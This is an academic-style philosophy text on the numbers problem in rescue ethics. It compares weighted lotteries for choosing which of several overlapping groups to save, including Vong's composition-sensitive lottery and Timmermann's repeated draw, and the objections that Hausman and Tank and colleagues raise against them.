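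On Vong's reading of Broome's theory, the sailor who lost the first lottery has had his chance, so the winner and the two newcomers should now get a 1/3 chance each. But then the first two sailors each started with only a 1/6 chance of rescue, while the later two get 1/3 only because they fell in later. Vong would ignore the first result and give all four a 1/4 chance. Broome objects that winning the first lottery would then make no difference, and that a sailor could win every round except the last and drown.

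Vong answers with a case in which a sailor wins a defective buoy and the captain then finds a good one. If the captain throws the good buoy to the winner and the defective one to the loser, it would be absurd for the winner to complain that he did not get what he won. Le Blevennec reverses the case, so that the winner was supposed to get the good buoy but the captain throws it to the loser and throws the winner the defective one. The winner's complaint then does not sound absurd. She concludes that winning a draw gives a person some claim to the prize. In Vong's original case, the winner does not complain because he is better off.

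Her solution, which builds on a suggestion by Broome, lets the earlier winner add the loser's chance to his own in the second draw. He enters that draw with a 1/2 chance, and the newcomers have 1/4 each. He had only a 1/2 chance of getting that far, so all four sailors have an overall chance of 1/4.

The same method works for John if he draws names. The person on the first rock wins the first draw. When John notices a fourth person, the winner keeps a 3/4 chance and the newcomer gets 1/4. Suppose the newcomer wins. When two more people come into view, she keeps a 4/6 chance and they get 1/6 each. John carries on to the second rock unless the new person on the first rock wins, which happens one time in six. From the start, each of the six had a 1/6 chance of being the final winner, and John never has to turn round without a draw.

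Le Blevennec's newcomers fall in after the captain has held a fair lottery, whereas John's newcomers were on the rocks all along. Someone who thinks John's first draw was faulty from the start may prefer to start again with six equal tickets. That also gives each person a 1/6 chance, but the winner of the first draw gets no advantage from having won it.

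## What if the same person belongs to more than one group?

In the cases so far, nobody belonged to more than one of the groups the rescuer could save. But a lifeboat may have several possible routes, and some swimmers may be reachable by more than one. Vong (2020), in *Weighing Up Weighted Lotteries*, calls these overlap cases. He argues that they force anyone who believes in lotteries to accept a weighted one, because an unweighted lottery is sometimes impossible and sometimes implausible.

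In one of his examples, six people are in danger and the rescuer can save only one of four couples: A and B, A and C, D and E, or D and F. A survives if the rescuer picks either of her couples, so her chance is the sum of B's and C's:

P(A) = P(AB) + P(AC) = P(B) + P(C).

If all three had the same chance *q*, *q* would have to equal 2*q*, which is true only when *q* is zero. The same goes for D, E and F, so all six people can have the same chance only if nobody is saved.

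The simple proportional lottery fails here too. Each couple contains two of the six people, so it should get a 1/3 chance, but four chances of 1/3 add up to more than one. Vong suggests giving each couple a 1/4 chance, which gives A and D a 1/2 chance of rescue and the others 1/4. Hausman (2022) notes in *Constrained Fairness in Distribution* that this makes the lowest chance as high as possible. B, C, E and F are all in different couples, so their chances can't add up to more than one and can't all be above 1/4.

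In other cases, the rescuer can give everyone an equal chance only by saving far fewer people than he could. Suppose there are 1,000 people, numbered 1 to 1,000, and he can save people 1 to 500, people 501 to 1,000, or people 2 to 999. Everyone has an equal chance only if he flips a coin between the two groups of 500 and never saves the group of 998.

### Comparative and absolute fairness

Vong's solution starts by distinguishing two kinds of fairness. Comparative fairness concerns how the rescuer treats people's claims relative to one another. Absolute fairness concerns how many claims he satisfies, regardless of that comparison. Hausman says that if the rescuer could give everyone all they are owed but gives everyone half, the result is comparatively fair but absolutely unfair. Tank and colleagues suggest that readers who do not think satisfying more claims is a matter of fairness call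 it the "greater number criterion" instead, since the argument does not depend on the name.

In the example with 1,000 people, flipping a coin between the groups of 500 is best for comparative fairness, and saving the 998 outright is best for absolute fairness. Vong wants a procedure that takes account of both kinds of fairness. In *Weighing up Weighted Lottery Approaches to the Number Problem*, presented at an Oxford seminar, Vong (2009) had already objected that saving the greater number gives nobody outside the largest groups any chance. In his doctoral thesis, *What to do when there isn't enough*, he argues that always benefiting as many people as possible is neither right nor fair.

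### How Vong's lottery works

Vong calls his procedure the exclusive composition-sensitive lottery. It has four steps.

1. Each of the *n* people in danger starts with an equal share of the chances, 1/*n*.
2. If a person belongs to only one group, her whole share goes to that group.
3. If she belongs to several, the rescuer counts her fellow members in each group, leaving out anyone who is in all of her groups. He divides her share between the groups in proportion to these counts.
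4. He adds up the shares and draws a group. If it lies entirely within a larger group that he could save, he draws again among the larger groups that contain it.

The third step leaves out people who are in all of her groups, because they survive whenever she does and so give her no reason to prefer one of her groups to another.

Hausman works through a case with four people, in which the rescuer can save either A, B and C or C and D. Each person's share is 1/4. A and B belong only to the group of three, so their shares go there, and D's goes to the pair. C belongs to both groups. She has two fellow members in the group of three and one in the pair, so two-thirds of her share goes to the three and one-third to the pair. The chances are

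1/4 + 1/4 + 1/6 = 2/3 for A, B and C, and 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3 for C and D.

C is certain to survive, A and B each have a 2/3 chance, and D has 1/3.

Dividing C's share equally between her two groups would be simpler, and would give the three a 5/8 chance. Vong rejects this procedure because of the case with the group of 998, where nearly everyone belongs both to that group and to one of the groups of 500. If they all split their shares equally, the 998 have slightly less than a 50% chance, so the rescuer is more likely to save 500 people than 998.

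Vong's own lottery avoids this. Person 2 belongs to the first 500 and to the 998. Person 1 is the only member of the 500 who isn't also in the 998, while 499 members of the 998 aren't in the 500. So 499/500 of person 2's share goes to the 998, and the same happens with everyone else who belongs to two groups. The 998 therefore have about a 99.6% chance. But persons 1 and 1,000 each have only about a 0.2% chance of rescue, compared with about 25% if people split their shares equally. Hausman thinks the equal split seems better in terms of comparative fairness, though he accepts that it is worse in terms of absolute fairness.

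### Timmermann's lottery with repeated draws

Timmermann's individualist lottery also needs an extra rule for overlap cases. If the rescuer draws C's name first, he knows that he must save her, but not whether to save her with A and B or with D. The natural solution is to keep drawing names from the people he can still save along with the earlier winners, until only one group is possible. After drawing C, he is equally likely to draw A, B or D, so he saves the group of three two-thirds of the time. He also saves that group whenever he draws A or B first, so its overall chance of rescue is 2/3, the same as in Vong's lottery.

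The two procedures always agree if nobody belongs to more than two groups. After the rescuer draws someone who is in two groups, he keeps drawing until he reaches a person who is in only one of those two. Vong counts these same people, the ones in only one of the two groups, when he divides a share.

They can disagree when people belong to many groups. In Vong's test case, the rescuer can save persons 1 to 500, persons 501 to 1,000, or any two of the 1,000 people. Suppose he follows Timmermann and draws person 300 first. He could save any of the other 999 people with her, so he draws again from those 999. If the second winner is also among the first 500, he can save that whole group. If not, he can save only the two winners. The chance that he saves 500 people is therefore 499/999, or about 49.95%.

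In Vong's lottery, person 300 has 499 fellow members in her group of 500 and one in each of 999 pairs, so the rescuer divides her share into 1,498 parts. Her group of 500 gets 499 parts directly. Another 499 go to pairs within that group, and if one of these pairs wins, the rescuer saves all 500 under the fourth step. The chance of saving a group of 500 is therefore 998/1,498, or about two-thirds.

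Timmermann's procedure makes the rescuer slightly more likely to save two people than 500. Vong calls this result "deeply implausible" and takes it as a reason to prefer his own lottery.

### Can a lottery always favour the larger groups?

Tank and colleagues reply that Vong's lottery has the same problem. They change the case so that the rescuer can save any three people instead of any two, and leave the groups of 500 unchanged. Vong's procedure then saves 500 people only about 25% of the time. If a chance just below 50% is enough to make Timmermann's lottery deeply implausible, a 25% chance should count against Vong's.

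Vong's stated requirement is that each of the largest groups should have a better chance than any smaller group. Timmermann's lottery meets it in the original case, since each group of 500 has almost a 25% chance and each pair has about 0.0002%. Pairs win slightly more than half the time only because there are so many of them. Vong's complaint therefore seems to rely on a stronger requirement, that the largest groups together should be more likely to win than all the smaller groups combined.

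Lotteries that give everyone equal influence can't always meet this stronger requirement, even when the groups don't overlap. Tank and colleagues imagine 1,500 people, of whom 500 form one group and the other 1,000 form 500 separate pairs. Each person's share can go to only one group, so the group of 500 has a one-third chance of rescue, and one of the pairs is rescued two-thirds of the time. On average the rescuer saves about 168 people, 332 fewer than if he had saved the largest group. With only two separate groups, the average shortfall is always less than the size of the smaller group, but here it is 332 even though every smaller group has just two members. This is a serious drawback of proportional chances that doesn't appear in the usual examples with two groups.

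Vong's weaker requirement also fails, in a case with only six people. The rescuer can save either persons 5 and 6 or any three of persons 1 to 4.

| Group | Members | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| First trio | 1, 2, 3 | 1/6 |
| Second trio | 1, 2, 4 | 1/6 |
| Third trio | 1, 3, 4 | 1/6 |
| Fourth trio | 2, 3, 4 | 1/6 |
| Pair | 5, 6 | 1/3 |

Persons 5 and 6 belong only to the pair, so the pair receives both of their shares, a total of 1/3. The four trios divide the remaining 2/3. Their members are in identical positions, so a lottery that treated the trios differently would make someone's chance of rescue depend on who she is. Each trio must therefore have a 1/6 chance, half that of the pair.

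Iwao Hirose and Ben Saunders both use the usual definition of a weighted lottery. Under that definition, no lottery that gives these six people equal influence counts as weighted. Each of the four trios must have a better chance than the pair, so the pair's chance must be less than 1/5. Persons 5 and 6 would then have less influence than everyone else.

However, the result is less strange than it seems. The rescuer still saves three people two-thirds of the time, and persons 1 to 4 each have a 1/2 chance of survival, compared with 1/3 for persons 5 and 6. The pair is the group most likely to be saved only because the other four people's support is spread over four groups.

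### Measuring absolute fairness by degree

Tank and colleagues conclude that these pass-or-fail tests are the wrong way to assess absolute fairness. A lottery can satisfy more or fewer claims, so a strict threshold can make a tiny difference look decisive and hide a large one. They accept that thresholds are sometimes useful in practice. For example, a hospital might refuse a scarce treatment to patients with less than a 30% chance of survival. But they see no need for thresholds when philosophers compare lotteries in theory.

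They suggest dividing the average number of people a lottery saves by the largest number the rescuer could save at once. A score of 1 means he is certain to save as many as possible. When he can save any pair, Timmermann's lottery scores about 0.50 and saves about 251 people on average, while Vong's scores about 0.67 and saves about 334. When he can save any three people, Tank and colleagues put the scores at 0.2538 for Timmermann's lottery and 0.2541 for Vong's, a difference of less than 0.2 lives on average. Vong's lottery does better in both cases, but the second difference is far too small to make one procedure plausible and the other deeply implausible.

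This measure is useful for comparing lotteries that already treat people equally. It can't justify holding a lottery at all, because saving the largest group outright always scores 1. It also doesn't determine how many lives a rescuer should give up for comparative fairness.

### Options that could never win

Hausman raises a different problem for Vong's lottery. Suppose that the rescuer, who can save either A, B and C or C and D, also lists two further options, saving only A and B or only B and C. He would never choose either of these, because he could save all three instead. But adding them raises the trio's chance from 2/3 to 11/16 and lowers D's from 1/3 to 5/16.

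This happens because C now belongs to three groups, two of which include B. Three-quarters of C's share ends up helping the trio, instead of two-thirds. D has good reason to object, since her chance has fallen even though the rescuer can save exactly the same people as before.

Hausman finds the same fault in two other procedures. One divides each person's share equally between her groups. The other starts with Kamm's proportional chances and scales them to add up to one. Timmermann's repeated draw, which Hausman leaves aside, does not have this problem, because it depends only on which people the rescuer can save together, and the extra options don't change that.

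| Procedure | Trio's chance with two options listed | Trio's chance with four options listed |
|---|---|---|
| Vong's lottery | 2/3 | 11/16 |
| Equal division of each share | 5/8 | 2/3 |
| Scaled proportional lottery | 3/5 | 7/9 |
| Timmermann's repeated draw | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The obvious remedy is to delete any group that lies entirely within another before calculating the chances. Hausman mentions this but thinks it doesn't explain why irrelevant options affect these methods or show which method is best.

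The remedy also removes the advantage of Vong's lottery in his own test case, because that advantage came entirely from pairs that the rescuer would never have saved on their own. If the rescuer removes the pairs that lie within a group of 500, person 300 has 499 relevant fellow members in her group and one in each of her 500 remaining pairs. The chance of saving a group of 500 is then 499/999, the same as in Timmermann's lottery.

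The effect is much larger with groups of three. Person 300 belongs to 374,250 trios that include people from both halves, and she has two fellow members in each. After the rescuer removes the redundant trios, 748,500 parts of her share go to the remaining trios and only 499 go to her group of 500. Vong's lottery then saves 500 people about 0.07% of the time, while Timmermann's does so about 25% of the time. Timmermann's lottery scores better here on the measure used by Tank and colleagues, who could not construct such a case.

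The list could also be made longer. A rescuer who can save 500 people can presumably save any 499 of them, or any 498. If he listed every smaller group within each 500, Vong's lottery would almost always save 500 people. The shift from 2/3 to 11/16 is small, but in larger cases the choice of list can almost entirely determine the result, so the lottery's supporters need a principled rule about which options belong on the list.

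### Should one formula balance the two kinds of fairness?

Even a lottery without this fault would face Hausman's broader objection. Vong looks for a single rule that combines comparative and absolute fairness, whereas Hausman would assess them separately and let the balance depend on the circumstances. He thinks comparative fairness means showing respect for individuals and absolute fairness means fulfilling duties to them. There is no reason to expect one fixed way of weighing the two against each other.

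In the four-person case, Hausman suggests that giving A, B and D a 1/2 chance each may be fairest comparatively, since C survives anyway. Saving A, B and C outright is fairest absolutely. Vong's 2/3 lies between these answers, but so do 3/5 and 5/8. Hausman sees no good argument for calling any of them the fairest overall without knowing what the good is and why people have claims to it.

He returns to the choice between groups of 500 and a group of 998 to show why this matters. If the good is a life-saving medicine, he would give it to the 998. If it is a seat at a presidential inauguration, it may matter more to treat everyone equally than to let nearly twice as many people attend. In other situations, possibly including the allocation of COVID-19 vaccines, a compromise may be appropriate.

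A supporter of lotteries can answer that the numbers problem already fixes most of these details. Everyone's life is at stake and all the claims are equally strong, so a formula for rescue cases need not also work for inauguration seats. This answer narrows the disagreement, but it doesn't help Vong much in the case of the 998. That case already involves a life-saving good and equal claims, and Hausman would still give persons 1 and 1,000 no chance. Vong's lottery gives each of them about one chance in 500, but saves about two fewer people on average.
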